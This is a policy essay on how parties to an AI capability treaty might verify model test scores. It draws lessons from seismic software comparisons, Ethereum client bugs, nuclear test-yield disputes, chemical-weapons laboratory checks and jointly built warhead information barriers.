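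This case is closer to a treaty test than flight control is, because nobody can check the software's picture of the rock directly, just as nobody has an independent record of a new model's true score. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes the 46-page document that Hatton and Roberts used to set the order of the steps and the value of every setting. The main sequence had 14 steps based on published methods, and the researchers compared the packages' results after each one.

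After the first step, which only read and converted the data, the packages agreed to within about 0.001 percent, apart from two subtle errors. By the fourth comparison point, the average disagreement was around 8 percent. It then rose to between 30 and 100 percent in the steps with the most calculation. A data compression step reduced it to about 20 percent, but it was back to around 100 percent by the time geologists would see the results. These figures exclude a common error, in which a package shifted the data by one or two positions, because the researchers corrected it before comparing.

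The researchers' 1994 paper reports in its abstract, reprinted in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), that disagreement grew by about 1 percent for every 4,000 lines of code. Hatton writes in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that geologists needed three correct significant figures to place a well reliably, but the packages agreed on only one or two, so a company could have drilled a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place.

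Other tests by Hatton and colleagues help to identify the cause:

| Comparison | Significant figures that agree |
|---|---|
| Precision of the arithmetic | 6 |
| One package on different machines and compilers | 4 |
| One package as its developers keep changing it | 1 to 2 |
| Separately written packages | 1 |

Different hardware explains only a small part of the disagreement, and the rest came mainly from mistakes in the code. The researchers reported several discrepancies to the packages' developers, who found a fault each time. Correcting the fault removed the discrepancy. The faults had been there for some time, even though every company had a quality system and a written testing policy. A looser specification increased the disagreement, which was two to seven times as large on a further 20 steps that used companies' own variants of a method.

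Majority voting would have been hard to apply because the results fell into distinct groups, and different packages were furthest from the rest at different steps. The errors also tended to follow the pattern of the data, so they could look like real features of the rock. As developers corrected faults, the packages' results moved closer together, but Hatton points out that nobody could tell what answer the results were approaching.

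Two harnesses' results would probably differ less than the seismic packages' did, because a seismic package performs hundreds of calculations on every data point and passes any error on to the next step. But the experiment is good evidence that comparing programs can find faults that years of ordinary testing and commercial use have missed.

In the third row of the table, successive releases of one package disagreed almost as much as packages from different companies. A single certified tool could have the same problem. Engineers will want to update it as models gain new abilities, and each update could move the score. The parties would need to approve every release and run it on a model they had already tested, or they could mistake a change in the software for a change in the models.

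### Ethereum's clients

Ethereum is the network behind the cryptocurrency ether. Participants called validators put up deposits and use programs called clients to vote on new blocks of transactions. Several teams write clients independently, and all the clients must agree on which blocks are valid. A block becomes final when two-thirds of the validators, weighted by deposit, have voted for it.

The effect of a bug therefore depends heavily on how many validators use the faulty client. If fewer than a third use it and it goes offline, the others can still finalise blocks. eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide to Ethereum, warns that if more than a third use it, its failure can stop finalisation. The network then gradually reduces the deposits of offline validators. A bug in a client used by more than two-thirds could be worse, because those validators could finalise an invalid block by themselves.

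Two bugs in January 2024 showed the benefit of running Ethereum on several independent programs, known as clients. CoinDesk (2024) reported that the first bug affected Besu, a client used by about 5 percent of validators. On 21 January, the second took Nethermind's users, about 8 percent of validators, offline after three releases of the client began rejecting blocks that other clients accepted. Figment's *Navigating the Nethermind Execution Client Issue* (2024) reports that participation in voting fell to about 91 percent, then recovered to about 99 percent after the developers released a fix within hours. Ethereum kept running, and the affected validators paid modest penalties.

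About 84 percent of Ethereum validators were using a single client, Geth, when a bug caused an outage in another client, Nethermind. A similar bug in Geth would have stopped the network from finalising blocks. Blockworks' *Big Geth users are diversifying their clients following Nethermind bug* quotes a developer who attributed Geth's popularity partly to its early start. Some large operators began moving to other clients after the outage.

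National testing tools could lose their independence in the same way. One state might release a good harness early, and the other might copy parts of it to save time. The treaty would still describe them as separate tools. The parties would need a list of the code and libraries the tools shared to know how much protection they had.

Explaining the fault also took longer than finding it. Nethermind's team said on 23 January that it would soon publish a full account of the failure, but later postponed this until after an upgrade on 13 March. EthStaker's log of the incident, *Nethermind validators offline 21 Jan 2024* (2024), still did not include one on 15 March. Treaty parties could not rely on the state that wrote a faulty program to explain it voluntarily, so the agreement should set a deadline for explaining each failure.

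Separately written Ethereum clients have also failed together. *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality* describes delays on 11 and 12 May 2023 involving the clients Prysm and Teku. Both received valid votes that referred to old blocks, and checking them took so much computing power that many validators could no longer do their normal work. These votes are an example of Eckhardt and Lee's hard inputs. Very long records of a model's work might overload two harnesses in the same way.

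*Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* describes how, in February 2025, most validators on Holesky, one of Ethereum's test networks, voted for an invalid chain of blocks because their clients could not detect the error. One client continued to produce valid blocks, but too few validators used it to finalize them. Validators who had backed the wrong chain faced penalties, and the correct chain took weeks to regain a two-thirds majority.

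Treaty parties with three tools could face the same problem, so they should compare results privately before announcing anything. A government that has publicly accused a rival of breaking the treaty, or cleared its own model, will find it hard to change its position if engineers later discover that the tool that disagreed with the other two was right.

### Mistakes that no disagreement reveals

The number of disagreements between two programs does not show how often both were wrong. In the earlier worked example, each harness failed on about 0.6 percent of records and both failed on 0.25 percent. Over 100,000 records, they would disagree about 700 times and share about 250 wrong verdicts. If each instead failed on 0.35 percent of records, but never on the same ones, they would still disagree about 700 times but share no wrong verdicts.

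Littlewood and colleagues add that a disagreement between programs in a working system can come from a software fault, a brief hardware problem, or a harmless difference between correct programs. Manufacturers had reported finding some software faults in their systems, none of them threatening, but had published little data. Knight and Leveson cite a report that about half of the European systems then using more than one program had faults common to several versions. That figure does not measure how often those faults caused failures.

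A failure that affects every computer at once may also be too rare to appear in many years of records. Ashmore and colleagues describe an Airbus A330 that landed in Taipei in June 2020. All three of its primary flight computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, and the aircraft lost its automatic brakes, its thrust reversers and the panels that help it slow down. The pilots braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet from the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other report of the problem. The crew knew immediately that something was wrong, but treaty parties might not if their testing tools failed.

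C compilers, which translate C programs into machine code, provide more encouraging evidence. In a blog post, *Independence in N-Version Programming*, the computer scientist John Regehr describes how his team generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. Over almost three years, the team reported about 300 bugs but never saw two independent compilers produce the same wrong result. Regehr suggests this is because most of the bugs were deep inside the compilers, where each compiler's developers had designed their own way of representing and improving code. The shared mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment were closer to the specification.

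If that explanation is right, two harnesses would be least likely to share faults in their internal code, such as the part that starts practice computers, and most likely to share faults in the rules for what counts as a solution. Faults in those rules are also the most likely to change the verdict without causing a crash.

When a reader asked about mistakes that every compiler makes, Regehr argued that behaviour shared by all compilers is probably right in practice and that the written standard should change to match it. For one unusual division, the standard seemed to define the result but most compilers treated it as undefined, and the committee was revising the standard to match them. Similarly, if two national harnesses both counted a doubtful type of answer as a failure for several years, that reading could become the accepted meaning of the treaty's limit, even if the negotiators had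 intended something stricter.

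## Arms control in which each side made its own measurements

From 1972 until the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons without certifying each other's measuring equipment. Each watched the other with its own satellites, antennas and seismometers and drew its own conclusions. This is the closest historical match for separate national tools because the parties were rivals and each had reasons to slant the results, whereas aircraft makers and oil companies compare computer programs for their own benefit.

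### Satellites that neither side certified

Arms control treaties call each side's own monitoring equipment "national technical means of verification". The phrase first appeared in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, then in the SALT agreements, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, and in the nuclear test treaties of the 1970s. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* points out that none of these treaties defines it, although they define types of missile in great detail. American officials did not want to list their methods, because a list would expose the secret ones and leave anything missing from it unprotected. American negotiators believed that the Soviet side did not want to recognise US listening posts in other countries.

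The parties promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them, but they left the term undefined. Neither had to approve the other's equipment, and the Soviet Union came to accept satellites quietly. It had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and at first called photography from space illegal too. It dropped that objection in 1963 without explanation, probably because it saw how useful its own satellites would be. American officials made this easier by refusing to discuss their satellites in public until 1978.

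Questions about what the satellites had seen went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a group of American and Soviet officials who met in private in Geneva. The commission could not rule on who was right. In 1973, for example, the United States detected extra silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields. Soviet officials said the silos were protected launch-control posts, and American analysts kept watching the sites until they were satisfied that this was true.

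Separate measurement worked because the negotiators chose limits that satellites could check. They limited launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes, because a state could hide missiles in a warehouse. A silo takes months to build and stays where it is, so two states that count silos with different cameras should get the same number. By contrast, an AI model is a file that its developer can copy, and nothing about the file or the building that holds it shows what the model can do.

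Satellites also let each side take measurements without entering the other's territory, and a state can sometimes test a foreign model the same way. If the developer publishes the model's weights, as several Chinese companies do, foreign engineers can run it on their own computers with their own test harness. If the developer only offers the model over the internet, the engineers can still test it, but the developer sees every task and could route suspected inspectors to a weaker model. A promise of non-interference would have to forbid this, and the inspecting state would struggle to detect a breach. Neither method allows a state to test a model before its release, when a test would be most useful.

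The promise not to interfere worked better for photographs than for radio signals. A missile on a test flight transmits measurements of its performance, called telemetry, and each side listened to the other's. A state can hide telemetry by encrypting it, whereas it has to attack a satellite to stop it taking photographs. The second SALT treaty (SALT II) limited how heavy a load a missile could carry but not how accurate it could be, and the data that show the load also help analysts estimate the accuracy. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union learned through espionage how much telemetry the Americans could pick up, and it began to encrypt its own. SALT II then allowed encryption except where it "impedes verification", but gave no clear test for when it did. In 1984 President Reagan formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule.

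The record of a model's test run has the same double use. It shows whether the model solved the task, and it may also show a rival how the developer taught the model to reason. If a treaty let the host state withhold whatever "verification does not need", the parties would probably repeat the telemetry dispute. The 1991 START treaty settled that dispute with a firmer rule that banned most encryption and made each side hand over recordings of its missile tests.

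### How Nevada rock made Soviet bombs look bigger

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a closer parallel to an AI treaty than SALT because it limited a quantity that each side had to estimate. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 3 July 1974. It banned underground nuclear tests with a yield (explosive energy) of more than 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The US defence secretary insisted on at least 150, most likely because that limit would disrupt the American weapons programme least.

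The parties agreed to overlook one or two slight, accidental breaches a year because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly. AI developers likewise cannot predict exactly how a new model will score. A treaty on models might therefore need a similar provision, which diplomats called the "whoops" clause. It would let a developer report an unexpectedly high score and hold the model back without penalty.

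Both countries planned to measure each other's explosions from a distance, in two steps. Seismologists first calculate a magnitude, m, from the size of the P waves, the fastest seismic waves, at many stations around the world. They then convert the magnitude into a yield, using a formula based on past explosions of known size. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula for large explosions at the American test site in Nevada:

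log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25m − 4.95

The formula gives yields that are far too high for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The *Executive Summary* of a 1988 study of seismic verification by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explains why. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps even partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of a seismic wave. The rock under the Soviet site is old, cold and solid, so it transmits the waves strongly and the same bomb looks bigger there. American scientists had already seen this effect in Alaska, where they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in 1965 and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

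Seismologists can correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount from the magnitude of each Soviet test. Every 0.1 they subtract lowers the estimated yield by a quarter. The magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests rose to about 6.2 in the years after the limit took effect in 1976. The table shows what Evernden and Marsh's formula gives for a test of that size.

| Correction to the magnitude | Who used or supported it | Estimated yield |
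|---|---|---|
| None | US government until 1977 | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | US government from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | Evernden and Marsh, for the Soviet Arctic site | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh, for Semipalatinsk | 173 kilotons |

The same seismic record could thus indicate a test at four times the limit or one slightly above it. The negotiators had foreseen this problem, and the treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct part of its test sites, so that the other could calibrate its formula. This exchange had to wait for ratification, and the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990, though the two sides did exchange data on ten past explosions in June 1988.

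Many experts doubted the value of figures that the other side could not check. If a state understated the yields of its calibration explosions, all its later tests would look smaller than they were. A host state could similarly supply an AI model for calibration and understate the model's capabilities.

### The fight over the correction

Soon after the limit took effect, the US Air Force unit that monitored nuclear tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the unit's scientific advisers agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting. According to van der Vink and Paine, they recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because they wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh call the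 figure "bureaucratic fiat".

The low correction reduced the risk of missing an illegal test, but it made legal tests near the limit look like violations. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Seismologists could check the correction with Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface. The hot rock deep under Nevada has little effect on the long Rayleigh waves that seismologists use. Evernden and Marsh compared the yields estimated from P waves and Rayleigh waves for 33 Soviet tests. Without a correction, the P-wave yields were three to four times as large. Subtracting 0.2 left a clear gap, but subtracting 0.35 at the Arctic site and 0.45 at Semipalatinsk closed it. A separate method based on P-wave travel times also gave 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

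Their article drew objections from Bache, Romney and colleagues (1988), in *Nuclear Test Estimates Yield Criticism*. Part of the difficulty was that nobody outside the Soviet Union knew the true yields. According to the minutes of a Defense Intelligence Agency panel, scientists can estimate the correction directly only where they know the yields, as they did for American tests. For Soviet sites they had to infer it from indirect evidence.

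Later work made Soviet compliance look more likely. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, found that even a single test area needed more than one correction. Magnitudes from opposite ends of the Shagan River area, where the Soviet Union held its largest tests in Kazakhstan, differed by 0.145. Unless this was corrected, two equal bombs would appear to differ in yield by about half. After improving the calculation, Sykes estimated that five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 exceeded the 150-kiloton limit, with yields of 157 to 170 kilotons. All five estimates were close enough to the limit to be consistent with compliance, although the method could not rule out breaches of 10 percent or less.

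The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit. By the same method, about as many American tests did. Some estimates would exceed the limit even if both states complied, because random error makes the estimate too high for about half of tests with a true yield of exactly 150 kilotons. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to clear the Soviet Union, was among the first to conclude from the pattern of yields that the Soviets were keeping to a limit consistent with the treaty.

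American officials also misdescribed the random error. They put the uncertainty of seismic estimates at a factor of two, which means that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. One official told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have a true yield as high as 300 "with 95 percent probability". In fact, a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less only about one time in 40. A 200-kiloton test would appear to comply with the 150-kiloton limit about one time in five, but three such tests would all appear to comply less than one time in a hundred.

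That calculation holds only for random errors. A wrong correction pushes every estimate in the same direction, so averaging over many tests does not remove it. This made it a more serious flaw in the American case than the factor of two that officials emphasised.

An inspecting state with its own harness could make the same mistake in good faith. Its engineers might suspect that their tests had missed some of what a rival's model could do, and add five points to the score to be safe. With a treaty limit of 50 percent, the state would then judge every model that scored above 45 to be in violation. The Soviet Union could not properly check the American calculation because the constants in the official formula were secret. A treaty on AI should make each state publish any allowance it adds to scores, and the evidence for it, before it tests a model.

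Publication might not be enough if the people who judge the evidence want a particular answer. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the agencies that decided whether the United States could verify limits on testing were opposed to further limits. These critics were not neutral either, since Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site. But the conclusions of Livermore and the Office of Technology Assessment support their technical case.

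### Two explosions measured by both sides

The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions on site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. Lamb explains that a larger bomb produces a faster shock wave at first, so analysts can work out the yield from the wave's speed.

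American officials gave CORRTEX an uncertainty factor of 1.3, against 2 for distant seismometers. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this comparison unfair to seismology. Most seismologists believed that they could already get close to 1.5 by combining several types of wave, and calibration of the Soviet sites could bring the factor down to about 1.3. If n methods each have an uncertainty factor K, and their random errors are independent, the combined factor is

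F = K^(1/√n)

Three methods with a factor of 2 therefore have a combined factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. Combining methods does not remove an error they share, such as a wrong calibration.

CORRTEX needed calibration too. For a test near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Analysts also have to choose which few milliseconds of data to use. Van der Vink and Paine cite a 62-kiloton American test in granite, for which one stretch of data gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons and a slightly shorter one gave 60. Analysts knew which to prefer from experience with similar American tests, but they had no such experience with Soviet sites.

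The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Seem Near Accord on Verifying Limited A-Tests* reported that Soviet officials thought distant seismometers were good enough, while the Americans thought they could be badly wrong. At their December 1987 summit, the two governments agreed to try both methods on the same explosions. The official American statement, published by the Reagan Library (1988), presented this Joint Verification Experiment as a way to reach agreement on verifying the 1974 treaty. Each country would set off one explosion of 100 to 150 kilotons at its own test site, and both would measure each explosion.

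According to JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988), a US government collection of translated press reports, each side in the experiment used its own seismic stations for the distant measurements and sent a team to the other's test site for the on-site ones. American specialists worked near Semipalatinsk from April, and Soviet equipment reached the United States in June. The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988 and the Soviet one on 14 September. The American share of the work cost about $25 million.

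Both governments kept the official yields secret. The figures in the table come from press reports, except for the 113-kiloton figure. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) calculated that one from two types of seismic wave.

| Explosion | Method | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | American CORRTEX, two cables | 155 to 163 kilotons |
| Nevada | Distant Soviet seismometers | 140 kilotons |
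| Semipalatinsk | American on-site measurement | 115 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk | Soviet on-site measurement | 122 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk | Sykes and Ekstrom, from seismic waves | 113 kilotons |

The three estimates for the Soviet explosion are within 8 percent of one another, closer than the stated uncertainties gave reason to expect. In Nevada, the Americans' preferred method gave a yield above the treaty limit for their own bomb, while the Soviet method gave one below it. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the headline "American Corrtex Registers American 'Violation'". The chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, replied that the yield was clearly below the limit. He may well have been right, since a method with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 would give a reading above the 150-kiloton limit about 30 percent of the time if the true yield was 140 kilotons. But his government had treated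 similar readings of Soviet tests as evidence of cheating.

Two explosions were too few to show which method was more accurate, and American officials continued to prefer CORRTEX. But the experiment helped the negotiators stop arguing over which single method to use. The head of the Soviet delegation, Igor Palenykh, told the newspaper *Izvestiya* that the task was to find a mutually acceptable combination of methods. The 1990 verification protocol allowed both on-site measurements and seismic readings from stations inside the testing country. The US Senate approved the treaty that September. The Soviet Union held its last test in October, before the new rules came into force, so the Americans never used them on a Soviet bomb.

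Treaty parties could repeat the experiment with two AI models, one from each state, and test both models with both national harnesses. If the harnesses agreed on the American model but differed by six points on the Chinese one, engineers would know to look for a prompt or tool that suited one model better than the other. A trial with the American model alone would have missed the problem, just as explosions in Nevada could not show how seismic waves travel under Kazakhstan.

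Such a calibration would not last as long for AI. The rock under a test site hardly changes, but a new model may respond differently to the same prompts and tools. The parties would need to repeat the calibration with each generation of models, perhaps several times a year.

### Four data centres for the same earthquakes

Checking a ban on all nuclear tests takes seismic stations around the world, because seismologists have to pick out a possible small explosion from many earthquakes and quarry blasts. In 1978 an international group of scientific experts proposed a shared system with more than 50 seismic observatories, an exchange of their data, and international centres to process the data, according to a Conference on Disarmament document.

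A progress report by the Conference on Disarmament (1991) describes the group's second trial, GSETT-2, which ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991. Thirty-four countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 consecutive days. National centres picked out the signals and sent them to four experimental international data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Analysts there worked out which signals came from the same event, and where and when each event happened. The four centres exchanged lists of events every day to reconcile their results.

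The four centres' results still differed a great deal. Only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins were reported by all four centres, and about 60 percent were reported by at least three. The remaining 40 percent came from only one or two centres. The experts noted that the results were not "essentially identical" and promised to study why.

The preliminary figures suggest several causes but do not show how much each contributed. The centres received about 65,000 signal reports, roughly 20 percent of them after the deadline. Analysts could match fewer than half of the signals to an event, partly because many stations had reported small local disturbances. Some centres also had software problems or too few staff. Two centres with correct programs could therefore have produced different lists from the different data they had at the time. States scoring the same AI test records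 would likewise have to confirm that their files were complete and identical before attributing a difference in scores to a fault in someone's harness.

Even if the centres had agreed on a list, it could have been wrong. Most larger earthquakes happen along the known boundaries of the Earth's plates, but the bulletins placed many of them elsewhere. The experts concluded that they would have to re-evaluate the bulletins, without the time pressure of the trial, before they could judge how well the system had worked.

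The 1991 report still assumed several international centres, but the next trial, which began in 1995, had only one, near Washington. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 kept the single centre and put it in Vienna. The results of GSETT-2 suggest one reason for the change, though cost and better communications probably mattered too. Each of the four centres needed its own staff and fast links to the others, and they had to reconcile their results every day. Most bulletins still arrived a day or two after the seven-day deadline. The centres also disagreed so often that comparing their results was a poor way to find mistakes.

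### One centre for the data, many states to judge it

The 1996 treaty has not entered into force, but the International Data Centre in Vienna already processes data from a worldwide network of stations. It lists events and uses standard criteria to screen out those that look natural. The treaty leaves it to the member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. They receive the raw data as well as the processed results and can analyse them with their own software. The experts of 1991 had similarly described identifying the source of an event as crucial to states' own monitoring, and did not include it in their trial.

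A state that suspects a nuclear test can request an on-site inspection and support the request with evidence from its own national technical means. If other states interpret the evidence differently, the treaty has no technical rule for deciding whose analysis is right. The inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote for it.

A mixed arrangement with one shared harness and separate scoring would divide the work in much the same way, if each state also decided for itself whether the model had broken the limit. But the host state would have to agree to release records of the model's work, whereas seismic waves cross borders without the testing state's consent.

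### Chemical samples sent to two laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires separate measurements in some cases. Inspectors analyse samples on site where possible. If they send samples away, at least two designated laboratories must analyse them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, chooses these laboratories from those that do well in its regular proficiency tests. The inspected state may keep part of each sample or take a duplicate to analyse itself.

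The OPCW also sends laboratories control samples whose contents it knows. Some contain a chemical that the laboratory should find, and others should contain nothing of interest. If a laboratory misses the chemical or reports one that is not there, the OPCW has reason to doubt that laboratory's other results.

Control samples can cause political trouble if their results leak. In 2018, after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of another substance, BZ. The OPCW answered that a chemical used to make BZ had been in a control sample prepared by its own laboratory. If parties to an AI treaty used control records, they would need to agree in advance when to identify them, so that nobody could present a planted error as a real result.

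The convention has no majority vote or tie-break for laboratories that disagree. OPCW staff compile all the laboratories' results in the inspection report, with details of the equipment and methods, so the member states that have to act on the results can see any conflicts. Those states then judge what the results mean, and the OPCW's Executive Council can take up any question of compliance.

Control samples would be easy to adapt to AI tests. The parties could add unmarked records with known verdicts to each batch they send to both national scoring programs. Unlike a comparison between the two programs, these controls could reveal a mistake that both make.

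## Arms control in which parties approved an instrument together

American treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia have mostly limited missiles, submarines and bombers. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, expect the next step to be counting the warheads themselves. A state can hide a warhead inside a building, so inspectors would have to go in and check that a sealed container holds what the host state says.

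Plutonium and enriched uranium give off gamma rays and neutrons that a detector can pick up from a few metres away. But a detailed reading can reveal secrets of a warhead's design. Engineers therefore add an information barrier, a set of hardware, software and procedures that hides the reading from inspectors. Inspectors see only a red or green light for each agreed question, such as whether the container holds more than 2 kilograms of plutonium.

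Inspectors see only a coloured light and cannot check it against the data behind it, so they have little reason to trust a device that the host built. The host will not let a foreign device near a warhead unless it understands every part of the device. This is the strongest case for a shared tool, and people who worked on such devices have made it. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) calls joint design "essential to ensure that both parties have confidence" in such a result. The slides for *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* summarise each side's traditional position as "we build it; we get it last". They add that the two sides can't both have it last, and that neither wants the other to build it.

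The argument applies only partly to AI. A host state can hand over the record of a test run without revealing the model's weights, so the case for a shared tool is stronger for the part of the harness that runs the model than for the part that scores it.

### The six Los Alamos steps

Duncan MacArthur, Danielle Hauck and Jonathan Thron set out the six-step Los Alamos procedure for satisfying both sides in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*.

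| Step | What the parties do | Worry that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint development | Design the device together and each keep an identical reference copy | Both sides: the other could build in a hidden feature |
| 2. Host certification | The host checks several finished copies | Host: the device could leak secrets or be unsafe |
| 3. Random selection | The inspectors choose one copy to use and at least one to take home | Inspectors: the host had the copies last and could have altered them |
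| 4. Examination at home | The inspectors' engineers test their copy in any way they like | Inspectors: a visit allows too little time and access |
| 5. Joint testing | Both sides test the chosen copy at the host's site | Inspectors: this particular copy may not work properly |
| 6. Measurement | Both sides use the device on the warhead | |

The first step is easier than it sounds because the two sides want mostly the same device. Ten of the paper's 14 design principles serve both, including simplicity, full documentation and a ban on functions the device does not need. Two matter mainly to the host, which wants to be sure the device holds no secrets when switched off and releases none if it breaks down. The other two matter mainly to the inspectors, who have to leave the device in a foreign building and need to know if anyone has tampered with it.

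Either side can veto the design. The paper treats this as a safeguard for the inspectors, whose needs might otherwise come second to protecting the host's secrets. It considers only the case in which both sides sincerely want the treaty to work.

Joint testing is the weakest step. Engineers normally test a detector on a sample that is new to it. Here the samples would be kilograms of plutonium that belong to the host and stay in its building, so the host would know which one was in the device. An inspecting state would have a similar problem testing a harness in the host's data centre. It could bring a published AI model with a known score as a test sample, but the host could easily tell that model from its own.

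### What random selection can catch

Suppose the host presents ten copies of the device and has secretly altered some of them. The inspectors choose one to use and one to take home. The host gets away with it if the first is an altered copy and the second is not. If it altered k copies, the chance of this is

(k ÷ 10) × ((10 − k) ÷ 9)

The host does best by altering five copies, which gives it a 28 percent chance of success and a 50 percent chance that an altered copy goes to a foreign laboratory. If the inspectors take three copies home, the host's best chance of success falls to 13 percent, which it gets by altering two copies at a 53 percent risk of discovery. If the host alters only one copy, there is a 10 percent chance that the inspectors will choose it for the measurement, however many others they take home. Making more copies would lower that figure, but each one costs money.

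These figures assume that the laboratory finds every alteration and that nobody tampers with the working copy after the choice. The second is hard to guarantee for a large machine deep inside the host's territory. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, write that the method "changes the problem" of authentication rather than solving it. Inspectors gain time and access but have to keep track of two sets of equipment. The researchers suggest building devices from small modules so that inspectors can take home one piece instead of a whole machine, though very small pieces are easier to lose track of.

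Random selection also does nothing about honest mistakes in the design, because all ten copies contain them.

For a harness, treaty parties would need random selection only for the computers, since the parties can check the code with digital fingerprints. The host could buy 20 servers of the same model, and the inspecting state could choose some to run the test and others to take apart. Servers that run large AI models are expensive, so the parties might prefer to select individual circuit boards.

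### The British and Norwegian device

Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. They agreed on one design, and each country built a prototype from it. The device had a gamma-ray detector and a battery-powered electronic unit made from standard parts. It showed a green light if it found the declared material and a red one if it did not, then deleted its data. The inspectors could ask the host to swap out any module so that they could examine it.

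Both prototypes worked in a 2009 exercise in Norway. Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and Britain sent the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. But the host supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and no one tried to authenticate it during the exercise.

The two countries swapped roles in 2010 at a British nuclear weapons site. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the Norwegian inspectors received no plans of the building and could not learn how the warhead containers were made. They left unsure whether the host could fool a detector from outside. The parties to an AI treaty could have the same difficulty with a harness they had all approved. An inspecting state that knows little about the data centre may be unable to rule out that the host has connected the harness to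 a weaker model.

Experts from two countries had worked on the design for five years when the device first measured real plutonium, in Scotland in 2012. The researchers then changed it to make its results more accurate. A second copy would probably have been inaccurate in the same way, so the parties needed samples of known composition to find the problem. In 2014 they tested the improved version on a set of internationally recognised samples.

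The researchers also wrote the device's software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code, to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. Both versions did the same calculation, though the researchers did not intend one to check the other. Ada is easier for people to read, but inspectors have to trust the compiler that turns it into machine code. Assembly code is much closer to what the machine runs, but it is laborious to read.

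In 2015 the device was still a research tool. *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) describes how Norwegian researchers later tried its method on used reactor fuel.

### The American and Russian devices

Britain and Norway are allies, so the work between the United States and Russia is better evidence of what rivals can do. In August 2000, American scientists showed Russian officials a device with an information barrier at Los Alamos. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* describes how the device checked six properties of the plutonium core of a real nuclear weapon without revealing secret data. The scientists first measured two unclassified samples and let the Russians see the details. After measuring the core, they remeasured whichever sample the Russians chose, to show that the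 device still gave the same answers. However, the Americans had built the device themselves.

The two countries came closer to joint development with a device called AVNG. It grew out of the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for ways to put surplus weapons material under inspection from 1996 to 2002. *AVNG* (Smith and Macarthur, 2019) reports that all three took part in the initial design, the United States paid for the final device, and a Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov built it. Three lights showed whether a container held plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kilograms, and whether the plutonium was of the kind used in weapons.

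Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, in *AVNG Authentication Features*, explain how the design addressed the risk of a device that works correctly only when observed. AVNG had an open mode, which displayed all the data from samples that were not secret, and a secure mode, which displayed only the lights. One computer took the measurements and a second controlled the display. Information could pass only from the first to the second, so the measuring computer could not detect which mode was in use.

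A harness could use the same separation. If the scoring program has no information about which model produced a record, or whether the run is a trial or the real test, biasing it toward one side is much harder. The parties would first have to remove the model's name and other clues from the record, and the model's writing style might still identify it.

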